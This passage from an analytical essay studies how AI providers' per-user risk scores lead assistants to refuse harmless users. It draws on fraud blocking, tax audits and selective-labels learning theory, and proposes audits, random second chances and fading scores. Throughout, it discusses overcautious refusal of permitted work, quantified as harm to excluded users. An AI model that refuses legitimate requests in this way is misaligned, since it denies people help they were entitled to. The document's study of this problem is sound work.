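Wrong guesses about refused users distort a provider's estimates more for groups it refuses more often. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated share of harmless members equals the share of the group that the provider refuses, multiplied by the average error in its guesses about those refused members. Suppose a provider's guesses are 20 percentage points too pessimistic for two equally harmless groups. If it refuses 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other, its estimates will be too low by 2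 points and 0.4 points, respectively. The group with more refusals will then look more dangerous, and the provider might use that to justify refusing it even more often.

### Putting limits on the error

A more cautious analyst would calculate how large the error could be instead of guessing each label. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from an assumption about how much refused people differ from accepted people with the same record. Let *H* = 1 mean that a user is harmful and, as before, let *D* = 1 mean that the provider answers. For each record *x*, the analyst chooses limits *a* and *b* such that

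*a* ≤ P(*H* = 1 | *D* = 0, *x*) − P(*H* = 1 | *D* = 1, *x*) ≤ *b*.

Suppose 3 percent of the users the assistant answers who have a certain record are harmful, and the analyst assumes that refused users with the same record are no safer and at most 5 percentage points riskier. Then between 3 and 8 percent of the refused users are harmful, so at least 4,600 out of 5,000 would be harmless. The analyst has to defend the 5-point limit with outside knowledge.

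Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences between people with and without loans suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants. They calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear. Readers who disagree about the size of the differences can then see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion. A provider could similarly ask how much more dangerous its refused users would have to be to justify refusing them.

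But this method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some chance of getting an answer, and a fixed threshold rules that out. Without overlap, the analyst has no 3 percent figure to start from, so the limits widen to 0 and 100 percent.

Even limits that wide can sometimes show that a rule is bad. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a test that can show a rule is needlessly inaccurate or unfair, whatever the missing labels are. If a rule fails, the method also produces an alternative that is more accurate for both groups compared and no less fair. A rule that passes could still wrongly exclude many people.

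### Rerunning the request without the score

An AI provider can repeat the same decision under different conditions, which courts and banks can't do. It could rerun a refused request as if it came from a user with no record, without sending the user the new answer, and ask experts whether the refusal was a mistake. No provider has reported running such a test on its risk scores, so what follows is a proposal.

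1. Draw a random sample of the requests that the provider refused from restricted users.
2. Run each request several times with the user's record in place and several times without it, keeping the conversation and the model version the same.
3. Store the answers securely and send none of them to the user.
4. Have experts judge each request and answer without knowing whether the record was in place.

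Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for their filter, which decides which tasks are worth running on an expensive model. They would run a small audit sample of the tasks the filter rejects. To measure how many tasks are worth running, they would also draw a sample independently of the filter and run each task in it repeatedly.

Repetition matters because refusals are partly random. Suppose that, out of 1,000 refused requests, the model answers 80 on an average rerun with the user's record in place and 680 without it. The score accounts for about 600 of the 1,000 refusals. The model would refuse about 320 of the requests whoever sent them, and the other 80 refusals were due to chance. If the experts judge 95 percent of the answers in both conditions to be safe, the score caused the model to withhold about 570 safe answers.

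Removing the record means removing everything the provider has derived from the user's past, including safety summaries and any increase in the filters' sensitivity. Removing only the risk score would make the rerun understate the record's effect. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, there may be no text to rerun. The provider could instead decide each of their requests both with and without the record when it arrives, and store only the results.

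If the assistant answers the hospital security tester's request about the holiday rota in a rerun without her record, but refuses it with her record, her score caused the refusal. Any reviewer can also see that the request was harmless. Her question about the login server is harder to judge. A rerun can show that the assistant would have answered a new user, but not who was asking or what she would have asked next.

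Experts will also disagree about borderline answers. In the cardiac arrest study by Shen and colleagues, experts rated the chance of recovery on a seven-level scale, from none to more likely than not, and the researchers warned against treating disagreement simply as error when the truth is unknowable. A provider should report how much its conclusion depends on the way it combines expert opinions. Suppose three experts judge 100 withheld answers, and at least one expert objects to 20 of them but a majority objects to only six. The provider wrongly withheld 80 answers if one objection is enough to justify withholding, or 94 if a majority must object.

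### Answering a random few

To find out what refused users would have done, a provider has to answer some of them. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, used this approach to measure its mistakes in blocking fraud.

Stripe's software gave each payment a fraud score of up to 100. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's methods, Manapat (2018) used a threshold of 50 as an example. When Stripe trained a new model a year after the first, using the same method, it did much worse in tests. Manapat attributed this mainly to the first model rather than to criminals adapting. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so Stripe had no outcomes for those payments. According to a summary of another Stripe talk published by PyData, a conference series for data scientists, models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget"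 how to detect fraud.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5 percent of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 payments score above the threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 1,000 turn out to be legitimate. Stripe can therefore estimate that about 20 percent of all the high-scoring payments, or 20,000, are legitimate, without knowing which ones.

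Stripe then improved the method by making the chance of approval depend on the score. A payment just above the threshold had a fairly good chance, since Stripe was least certain about those, while one with a score of 100 might have only a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance. This reduced the cost of the experiment, but Stripe could no longer count all the sampled payments equally.

### Weighting the sample

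The probability that a case enters the sample is its *propensity*. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for unequal propensities by counting each sampled case as one divided by its propensity. If *p*ᵢ is the propensity of account *i*, and *h*ᵢ is 1 if the account proves harmful and 0 if not, the estimated number of harmful accounts is

*Ĥ* = Σ *h*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ,

where the sum covers only the sampled accounts. The estimate is right on average because a harmful account with a propensity of 1 in 200 enters one sample in 200 and then counts 200 times.

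Suppose a provider restricts 50,000 accounts, 40,000 with medium risk scores and 10,000 with high ones. It lifts the restriction on a random 2 percent of the medium-score accounts and a random 0.5 percent of the high-score accounts, then investigates what those users do.

| | Medium score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted accounts | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Propensity | 2% | 0.5% | |
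| Accounts sampled | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Sampled accounts that prove harmful | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Weight of each sampled account | 50 | 200 | |
| Estimated harmful accounts | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Estimated harmless accounts | 39,600 | 9,000 | 48,600 |

The weighted estimate is 1,400 harmful accounts, or 2.8 percent. Without weights, the estimate would be 13 out of 850, or 1.5 percent, because the sample contains too few high-score accounts.

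These estimates rest on very few harmful accounts. Each one found in the high-score group adds 200 to the estimated total, so finding a sixth there would have raised the overall estimate from 2.8 to 3.2 percent. With 5 harmful accounts out of 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for the high-score group runs from about 3 to 22 percent, or roughly 330 to 2,180 accounts. For both groups together, a standard approximation gives a range of about 520 to 2,280 harmful accounts, or 1.0 to 4.6 percent. The 50 high-score accounts contribute about nine-tenths of the variance in the combined estimate.

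The same small sample is much more informative about wrongful exclusion. If at most 22 percent of the high-score accounts are harmful, at least 78 percent are harmless. The provider can't tell whether it is stopping 300 attackers or 2,000, but it can be fairly confident that more than three-quarters of the people with high-score accounts have done nothing wrong.

The provider would need about four times as many high-score accounts to halve the uncertainty about that group. It could also keep the sample at 850 accounts but draw 484 from the medium-score group and 366 from the high-score group. This would nearly halve the overall uncertainty, but the provider would then be answering about 41 harmful accounts instead of 13. If investigators can judge the accounts without anyone answering them, this split is better.

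Very small propensities make the estimates unstable. When Stripe tracked its error rates over a moving 90-day period, a single payment with a propensity of 1 in 10,000 counted as 10,000 payments, so the rates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) reduced a similar instability by also learning from the records of refused people, which lacked only the outcomes. A provider has such records too, though they can't replace the sampled outcomes.

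### What carries over from payments to accounts

Stripe's method is most useful for testing a more lenient threshold before anyone adopts it. In Manapat's example table of four payments, raising the threshold from 50 to 62 would have released a legitimate payment with a weight of four and let no extra fraud through. In the example above, the provider can estimate that lifting the restriction on all medium-score accounts would release 39,600 harmless people and 400 harmful ones.

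Businesses that use Stripe can't measure wrongful exclusion from their own records alone. Stripe tells businesses that want to make exceptions for certain blocked payments, in its documentation, that they have "no way of knowing" which would have proved fraudulent, and advises them to look through the payments themselves. To learn how blocked cases would turn out, whoever controls the blocking must let a random few through.

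Labels are harder to get for AI accounts than for card payments. Stripe could wait about two months for cardholders to dispute fraudulent payments, but an AI provider has to rely on investigators. If the investigators missed half of the harmful accounts among the 850, the true figure would be about 2,800 instead of 1,400.

The provider also has to choose the unit it samples. Manapat warned that the method assumes independent cases, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. He therefore proposed allowing or blocking a whole payment session at once. For an AI assistant, the natural unit is the account. If the provider answered a random 2 percent of the tester's requests, she might get help with the login server's weakness and a refusal when she asked how to repair it. The provider should instead draw once for her whole account and keep the result for a few weeks. If one attacker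 owns 30 accounts, those accounts should share a single draw.

A random hold-out also tests what the restriction itself does. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that automated decision systems should be judged by what they change, not only by how well they predict. They mention a school early-warning system in Wisconsin that appeared to have little or no effect on students' success. A risk score could likewise predict misuse well while the restriction achieved little, perhaps because attackers opened new accounts and harmless people gave up. The provider could estimate how many people the restriction drives away by comparing the 850 released accounts with similar restricted ones.

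Some accounts may be too dangerous to answer even once. Their propensity is zero, so the formula can't include them, and the provider should report them separately instead of assuming that they resemble the rest. It can still investigate a random sample of them and apply the same weights to the findings.

### What an audit should record

A provider can't reconstruct most of the data needed to audit risk scores afterwards. Stripe stored each payment's score, its propensity, the decision the model would normally have made and the decision Stripe took. The audit would need these and a few more items.

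| Record for each decision | Use |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold and versions of the model and filters | Repeating the decision later |
| Decision with the score and decision without it | Finding restrictions that only the score explains |
| Propensity and result of the random draw | Weighting the sample |
| Whether the request or refusal raised the score | Detecting feedback loops |
| Start and end of the restriction, and why it ended | Measuring time until release |
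| Label, who assigned it and how certain they were | Counting false positives |

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but its list of such systems doesn't cover per-user risk scores in AI assistants. Providers would therefore keep such records mostly by choice, or because a regulator asked for them under another law.

The headline figure should be the estimated number of harmless people under restriction, with its confidence interval. The share of restrictions that happen only because of the score should appear next to it. If removing the score eliminates 60 percent of refusals, changing the scoring rules could help many people. If it eliminates only 5 percent, the provider should look at the filters that apply to everyone.

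The audit should also report how long harmless people wait to regain access, but an average can be badly misleading. Suppose the system restricts 100 harmless people on the same day. Sixty get their access back after an average of seven days, and 40 are still waiting after 90 days. The seven-day average leaves out the 40 people with the longest waits. A better report would give the share still restricted after 7, 30 and 90 days. It should separately count people who stopped using the assistant, since the end of a restriction doesn't help someone who has already left.

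### Comparing groups

A difference in restriction rates between groups doesn't alone show that a score is unfair, because more people in one group might intend misuse. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, addressed this problem in New York City, where judges released white defendants more often than black ones. Because judges were assigned almost at random, they could estimate each group's average risk of misconduct by extrapolating from strict and lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from the judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk.

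A provider with a single threshold can't copy the method, but it could use a random sample to estimate how many harmless users in each group are restricted. The provider may not know its users' race or religion, and asking would create a new privacy problem. But it usually knows their country, language and account type, and some users volunteer their occupation.

The sample must include enough accounts from each group. If a tenth of the 50 high-score accounts belong to users in one country, the provider has only five accounts from that group. Even if all five proved harmless, the true share of harmless accounts in the group could be as low as 48 percent. The provider can sample small groups more heavily, as long as it records their higher chance of selection and weights the results to correct for it.

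### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside the company can't see users' risk scores, but they can compare accounts that differ only in their history. They could open 20 pairs of accounts, matching each pair on subscription, country and age, and pick one account from each pair at random. For two weeks, they would use that account to ask legitimate security questions, such as exercises from a university course, and the other to ask about cooking. They would then send the same ordinary requests from both accounts at the same times, including a request for help with the tester's holiday rota. They would record refusals, delays, warnings and, where the software shows it, which model replied.

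Suppose six of the security accounts end up with slower or weaker answers and none of the cooking accounts do. If account history made no difference, all six restricted accounts would be in the same group, whether security or cooking, in only about one in 32 experiments. The researchers should count accounts rather than requests, because a hundred delayed answers on one account result from a single restriction, and counting them separately would make weak evidence look strong.

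Such a test could show that harmless histories lead to restrictions and roughly how long these last, but not how many real users have such histories. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because two weeks of coursework may raise fewer flags than a professional tester's normal day of work. The provider might also notice 40 similar new accounts and restrict them all for that reason, so researchers would do better to recruit volunteers with existing accounts or get the company's permission first.

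## When should a provider answer users it would otherwise refuse?

A provider can estimate how many harmless users it has shut out by lifting the restrictions on a random sample, but it still has to decide what to do about the rest. Answering more of them would help the harmless users and let the provider identify them. It would also help some attackers. Computer scientists call this kind of deliberate risk-taking *exploration*, and they have worked out how much of it a decision-maker needs and how much loss it causes.

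### Tasting apples

The simplest model comes from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner looks at apples one at a time and tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. Spam filters have the same problem, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting*. People rarely check their spam folder, so a filter gets corrections mainly for messages it let through.

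Helmbold, Littlestone and Long later showed how to convert an ordinary learning method into one that copes with the missing feedback. Suppose that a method would wrongly taste at most *M*₊ apples and wrongly discard at most *M*₋ if somebody told it the truth every time. The converted method, which learns only from the apples it tastes, makes at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋)

mistakes on average over *T* apples. One of their algorithms works by tasting, at random, some of the apples it would otherwise discard, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains.

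The square root comes, roughly, from balancing two kinds of mistake. If the learner tastes each unpromising apple with probability *p*, it tastes at most about *pT* extra rotten ones. A wrong belief about good apples lasts until a random taste exposes it, which takes 1/*p* good apples on average, so *M*₋ wrong beliefs make the learner miss about *M*₋/*p* good apples. The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TM*₋).

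With *M*₊ = *M*₋ = 10, the learner should taste about 3.2 percent of the unpromising apples in a series of 10,000, and the formula allows up to 642 mistakes. In a series of a million, it should taste only 0.32 percent, and the formula allows up to 6,335. A learner who was told the truth about every apple would make at most 20 mistakes in either series. Missing feedback raises the limit on mistakes considerably, but the limit falls from 6.4 percent of the apples in the shorter series to 0.6 percent in the longer one.

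Raman and colleagues give an example that, applied to an assistant, shows why a strict start is worse than a lenient one. If exactly one kind of request is dangerous and the provider doesn't know which, it can answer everything until the first harm occurs, and that one mistake reveals the dangerous kind. If instead exactly one kind is harmless, a provider that refuses everything will never discover it, and even the best strategy makes a number of mistakes that grows with the square root of the number of requests. One mistake would be enough in both cases if the provider also learned whether the requests it refused were harmless.

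A provider could also choose which restricted users to answer first, much as a company reads all its job applications before deciding whom to interview. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) analysed this version in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. In some problems, choosing the order reduces the number of mistakes to roughly the logarithm of the number of cases, *T*. By their criterion, though, the provider with a single harmless kind of request still makes about √*T* mistakes.

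All these results assume that every mistake is equally bad. In this model, helping an attacker write malware is no worse than refusing to help a student with an essay, so the results show how to learn but not whether learning is worth the harm.

### Some chance for everyone

Kilbertus and colleagues define an *exploring policy* as a decision rule that gives every kind of person in the population some chance of acceptance. They prove that data collected under any such rule are enough, in principle, to find rules that perform arbitrarily close to the best one.

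Their proof uses a rule that accepts everyone the best rule would accept, and everyone else with probability 1/*n*. With *n* = 100, a provider would answer all the users it should answer and 1 percent of the others. As *n* grows, the loss from the extra acceptances shrinks towards zero, but everyone's chance of being accepted stays above zero. Inverse propensity weighting then corrects for the unequal chances. The guarantee assumes plenty of data, but accepting users with a probability of one in a million would produce hardly any data about them.

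For practical use, Kilbertus and colleagues propose a *semi-logistic policy*. It gives each person a number *s*, which is higher for more promising cases. If *s* is at least 0, the person is certain of acceptance. Below that, the chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

or 27 percent at *s* = −1, 4.7 percent at −3 and 0.7 percent at −5. Nobody whom the current model considers safe has to take part in a lottery.

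The researchers tested exploring rules on records of offenders from Broward County, Florida, in a simulation with 200 rounds of parole decisions. The simulated authority learned whether someone was rearrested within two years only if it had released that person. Fixed thresholds did slightly better at first, but after about 100 rounds the exploring rules were ahead, even counting all the losses from exploration up to then. They also released white and non-white offenders at more similar rates. The researchers treated the records as the full truth, although earlier court decisions had probably affected who was in them.

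A lottery may still seem unfair, because two security testers with identical records could send the same request and only one of them would get an answer. Rateike and colleagues add that, under Kilbertus and colleagues' method, the same person can get very different results at different times or when training starts from different random values.

The lottery can be defended because a fixed threshold would refuse both testers, so a small chance of an answer makes neither worse off. But the tester who loses gets no reason that relates to her, which is hard to accept if her job depends on the answer. Kilbertus and colleagues themselves say that deciding by chance needs a wider ethical discussion in fields such as criminal justice.

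A provider can explore without randomising, for example by accepting every hundredth person it would otherwise reject. Devale and colleagues report in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) that, where some rule fits every case, learners that never randomise make about √(log *T*) times as many mistakes over *T* cases as learners that do. That factor is a little under 4 for a million cases, ignoring constants. The greater drawback for a provider is that an attacker who knows the rule can predict its decisions and try to be the hundredth person.

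### Starting lenient and becoming stricter

Another way to explore without a lottery is to accept everyone in a group until there is enough evidence about the group. Wei (2020) calculated the best way to do this for a stream of people with identical records in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*. As in the lending example of Kilbertus and colleagues, accepting someone earns 1 − *c* if it turns out well and loses *c* if it turns out badly, while rejecting someone earns nothing.

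The decision-maker keeps track of the number of outcomes seen so far, *n*, and the share of them that were good, *p̂*. The value of being in that position is

*V*(*n*, *p̂*) = max{*p̂* − *c* + *γ*[*p̂V*₊ + (1 − *p̂*)*V*₋], 0}.

Here *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the values of the decision-maker's position after one more good or bad outcome, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes future gains count for less than present ones. The term *p̂* − *c* is the expected gain from accepting the next person, the bracket is the future value of knowing more, and the 0 is the value of rejecting everyone from then on. Accepting can therefore be right even when *p̂* is below *c*. Wei proves that the best threshold starts below *c* and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate.

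An example with invented figures shows why a provider benefits from being lenient early. Suppose it doesn't know whether 3 or 9 percent of the 5,250 people it restricted earlier are malicious, and considers both equally likely. Suppose also that answering a harmless person does 1 unit of good and answering a malicious one does 19 units of harm. At the average estimate of 6 percent, each answer does a net 0.2 units of harm on average, so a provider that ignores the value of learning the true percentage refuses everyone.

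If the provider instead answers 200 of them once and investigates them, it expects to lose 40 units. It should find about 6 malicious people if the true share is 3 percent and about 18 if it is 9 percent, which is usually enough to tell which share is correct. If the share is 3 percent, each later answer gains 0.4 units. Since there is an even chance of this, the expected gain from answering the other 5,050 people just once is about 1,010 units, roughly 25 times the expected loss from the test. If the group had only 200 other people, the expected gain from their next request would only offset that loss.

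A decision-maker that follows Wei's rule can still stop accepting people too soon. Once it rejects everyone, it sees no more outcomes, so early bad luck can make it permanently reject a mostly harmless group. This is rational if it values the future less than the present. Wei shows that a decision-maker that cares only about its average result over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of accepting people, much as an exploring policy does.

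Wei also points out a "sequence unfairness" in the approach: people who arrive early get a more lenient rule than those who arrive later. In the example, 200 people get an answer while thousands with the same record wait for the provider to see how those 200 behave. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to populations with different kinds of people by running a separate rule for each kind. In tests on artificial and real data, this consistently earned more than competing methods.

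### Limiting how far the risk goes

Giving everyone a chance means sometimes answering the people most likely to be dangerous. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes limiting both how often a decision-maker accepts people it would normally reject and how far below its normal standard it will go. For example, a provider that normally refuses users with risk scores above 5 percent might occasionally answer users with scores of up to 10 percent, but nobody above that. Both limits can change as the evidence improves.

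The provider then gets no data on people beyond the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can still correct a biased picture of the population, as long as the scores have a distribution with a single peak. A provider can't assume this, because harmless security testers and attackers, for example, may both have very high scores, with few people in between.

Yang and colleagues also consider *intermediate actions*, such as giving a small loan to someone who asked for a large one. This costs less if the borrower defaults, but it is weaker evidence, because someone may repay a small loan and still default on a large one. In their model, giving everyone in the exploration range the full loan corrects the data faster but costs more under certain conditions.

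An assistant can do something similar by explaining how a type of security flaw works without writing code that exploits it. The tester would probably then ask how to fix the flaw, which would be some evidence in her favour, though a patient attacker could ask the same question.

### Tax audits and job interviews

The IRS, the American tax authority, mostly audits returns that look suspicious, but it has long audited some at random too. It selects about 15,000 returns a year this way, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The IRS uses these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which it put at $441 billion, and to train one of the models that pick suspicious returns. It keeps the results of targeted audits out of that model's training data, which prevents a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

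Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether a single audit programme could both collect unpaid tax and estimate its total. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to represent all taxpayers. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment collected about as much money as more sophisticated methods, but gave substantially wrong estimates of the total unpaid tax. Including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced this error, though it was not guaranteed to eliminate it.

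Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, comes with such a guarantee. It has four steps:

1. Predict the underpayment on every return, and audit a few of the highest for certain.
2. Sort the others into groups with similar predictions.
3. Draw a group at random, with better odds for groups with higher predictions, then draw a return at random within it.
4. Correct for the unequal chances of selection with inverse propensity weighting.

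A single setting controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions. Favouring them more collects more money but makes the estimate of unpaid tax less precise. Overall, the method collected roughly as much as the competing methods.

This study is good evidence that exploration can be cheap, but it also suggests that exploration doesn't always improve decisions, since the purely targeted method, which did no exploration, collected plenty of money. The study's data came entirely from random audits, so even that method started with a representative sample. A provider with a strict threshold may have more to gain from exploring.

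Answering users a provider would otherwise refuse also burdens different people than random tax audits do. Critics of those audits object that honest taxpayers have to justify every line of a correct return. When a provider answers these users, the honest ones get answers they would otherwise have missed, and the risk falls on whoever an attacker might harm.

Henderson and colleagues also tried a *confidence-bound* method, which favours cases that the model is unsure about. It makes many predictions for each return, takes their average and adds a bonus that depends on how much they vary. A provider could do the equivalent by judging each user by the lowest risk consistent with the evidence. Suppose two users each have a score of 6 percent. The true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 percent for a user who has had three exchanges, but only 5.5 to 6.5 percent for one who has had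 300. If the provider answers only users whose lowest plausible risk is below 5 percent, it would answer the newer user, about whom it has more to learn, and refuse the other.

In the tax data, this method selected more high-income people for audit because the model's predictions about them were less certain, but it didn't collect more money. Uncertainty is therefore a poor guide when it comes from cases that are hard to predict. The method has a further problem when used for an assistant, because an attacker can become a newcomer again by opening another account.

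The idea has worked better in hiring. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used a large American company's recruitment records to test an algorithm that scored applicants higher when their quality was more uncertain. The applicants it chose for interviews were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose, and were more diverse. A conventional algorithm also improved hiring rates, but picked far fewer black and Hispanic applicants. The economists had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, so their comparison also has a selective labels problem.

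### What a second chance costs

The same reasoning gives a condition for answering one restricted user. Let *r* be the probability that the user is malicious. Count the benefit of answering a harmless user as 1 unit, let *k* be the harm from answering a malicious one, and let *V* be the value of what the provider learns. The provider should answer if

(1 − *r*) + *V* > *kr*.

A provider should answer when the benefit to harmless users plus the value of the information, *V*, exceeds the expected harm. A provider that ignores learning leaves out *V*, so it should answer when *r* is below 1/(1 + *k*). A threshold of 5 percent implies that *k* = 19, so a provider that chose it because it sounded cautious is in effect treating help for one attacker as being as bad as refusing 19 harmless people.

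The restricted users in the 100,000-user example had a score of 5.7 percent. Answering one of them produces 0.943 units of expected benefit and 1.086 units of expected harm, a net loss of 0.143 units. The table shows what happens to all 5,250 of them, assuming that everyone keeps sending requests and that the provider restricts people again after any new suspicious exchange. As before, 95 percent of harmless people's exchanges are clean, compared with 70 percent of malicious people's.

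| | Harmless people answered | Malicious people answered | Net benefit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second chance | 4,950 | 300 | −750 | −750 |
| Next request | 4,703 | 210 | +713 | −38 |
| Request after that | 4,467 | 147 | +1,674 | +1,637 |

The benefit of giving users a second chance almost outweighs the risk after one further request and clearly outweighs it after two. The remaining users are a safer group after each harmless exchange, because malicious people drop out faster than harmless ones.

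This depends on people coming back. If *g* is the chance that a user who is still getting answers sends another request, the total over all future requests is

4,950 / (1 − 0.95*g*) − 5,700 / (1 − 0.7*g*),

where 5,700 is 19 times the 300 malicious people. The total is positive if *g* is above about 38 percent. A second chance is therefore worth giving to the hospital's tester, who uses Codex every day, but possibly not to somebody who asks one question a year. A provider that waits too long may also find that the harmless people have already moved to another assistant.

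The result changes completely when the possible harm is greater. The table shows the outcome for a user with a score of 5.7 percent at different values of *k*.

| Harm of answering a malicious user (*k*) | Threshold | Net value of one answer now | Clean exchanges needed to get below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | +0.94 | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | −0.14 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | −4.8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −56.2 | 14 |

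At *k* = 1,000, a single second chance isn't justified, because one clean exchange is far too little evidence. If the provider kept answering until people had 14 clean exchanges, it would lose about 942,000 units in the process. Only about 2,400 harmless people would complete the run, and each would have to send about 390 more requests to make up the loss, even if no further harm occurred.

This harm falls mostly on people other than the provider and its users. A bank risks its own money when it explores, but if Codex helps somebody break into a hospital, the provider's experiment harms patients who never agreed to it. A provider that counted only its own losses, such as legal costs and bad publicity, would set *k* too low and explore too much.

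Refusals can also harm outsiders. If the tester can't get help with the login server, its weakness may go unfixed, and a thief could exploit it with other tools, putting the same patients at risk. So *k* should include only the harm that the answer adds, and the benefit of an answer should include the protection it gives to others. Reasonable people will still disagree about these numbers, and some will reject the calculation for the worst harms because they think convenience for many users can't compensate for many deaths.

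### Matching the second chance to the harm

Since the threshold depends on *k*, it should vary with the request as well as the user. Help with a holiday rota can do very little damage. At *k* = 0.1, the provider should answer anyone whose chance of being malicious is below 91 percent, which includes nearly every restricted user. On this reasoning, a risk score based on security questions should hardly ever delay or block help with a rota.

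When a wrong answer could do limited damage, as at *k* = 19, restricted users should get second chances regularly. For example, a provider could answer their questions about security flaws that any textbook explains. The calculation even supports answering everyone in the example at once. A provider that doubts its estimates could begin with a few hundred people, as in Wei's approach, and continue if they prove as harmless as expected.

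For more serious harms, a limited answer can be better than a full answer or a refusal. Suppose *k* = 100 and a general explanation provides 60 percent of the benefit of a full answer but only 5 percent of the harm. At a score of 5.7 percent, a full answer loses 4.8 units, while the explanation gains about 0.3. The explanation is worth giving even if the provider learns nothing from it. It would probably also annoy people less than a refusal, as partial answers did in the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected.

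A provider shouldn't explore at all when its help could contribute to mass casualties, for example through biological weapons. Exploration means making tolerable mistakes and learning from them, but one mistake here could outweigh everything the provider ever learned. At *k* = 1,000, the threshold for refusal is 0.1 percent, and even a new user without any flags scores 1 percent in the example. The provider should therefore refuse these requests from everyone who hasn't shown a legitimate purpose, for instance through trusted access. It can still look for wrongful refusals by investigating cases without answering the requests.

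### Letting scores fade

Outside the most dangerous category, a provider can give everyone a second chance by making flags count for less as they age. This is a form of exploration that doesn't involve choosing users at random, because two people with the same record wait the same length of time.

In the example, one suspicious exchange multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 6, which raises the score from 1 to 5.7 percent. Suppose the logarithm of that factor halves every 30 days. After 30 days the factor is √6, or about 2.4, and the score is 2.4 percent. If *m* is the number of flags, the score falls back to 5 percent after

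30 × log₂(*m* ln 6 / ln 5.21)

days, where 5.21 is the factor that corresponds to a score of exactly 5 percent. That takes about 4 days with one flag, 34 days with two and 133 days with twenty. Each doubling of the number of flags adds another 30 days, so somebody with a long record waits much longer than somebody flagged once by accident, but nobody waits for ever.

A faded score may understate the risk from an attacker who waits without changing their intentions. The provider accepts that risk in exchange for new evidence, and should let flags fade more slowly where the possible harm is greater. Fading also does little for the hospital's tester while her job keeps adding flags. Counting the twenty flags from that job as a single piece of evidence would help her more.

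### Attackers with many accounts

A lottery favours whoever has the most tickets. If a provider releases each restricted account with a probability of 1 percent, a harmless person with one account has a 1 percent chance of release. An attacker with 500 accounts has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99 percent

of getting at least one released, and can expect about five. Reducing the release rate to 0.01 percent would cut the attacker's chance to about 5 percent, but a harmless person would then have only one chance in 10,000.

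A better approach is to make extra accounts less useful. A provider can treat accounts that seem to belong to the same person as one, and it can reserve second chances for accounts that would be hard to replace, such as those with a long history or a verified owner. Both measures disadvantage some harmless people. Colleagues who share an office network may look like a single person, and people who are new or can't prove their identity will get fewer chances.

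The number of accounts also affects which kinds of requests a provider should explore by randomly answering some users it would otherwise refuse. If an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, one released account is of limited use, and the provider has time to notice a pattern and restrict the account again. If a single answer is enough to do serious damage, the provider should assume that a determined attacker will eventually be selected, and shouldn't use random selection for that kind of request.
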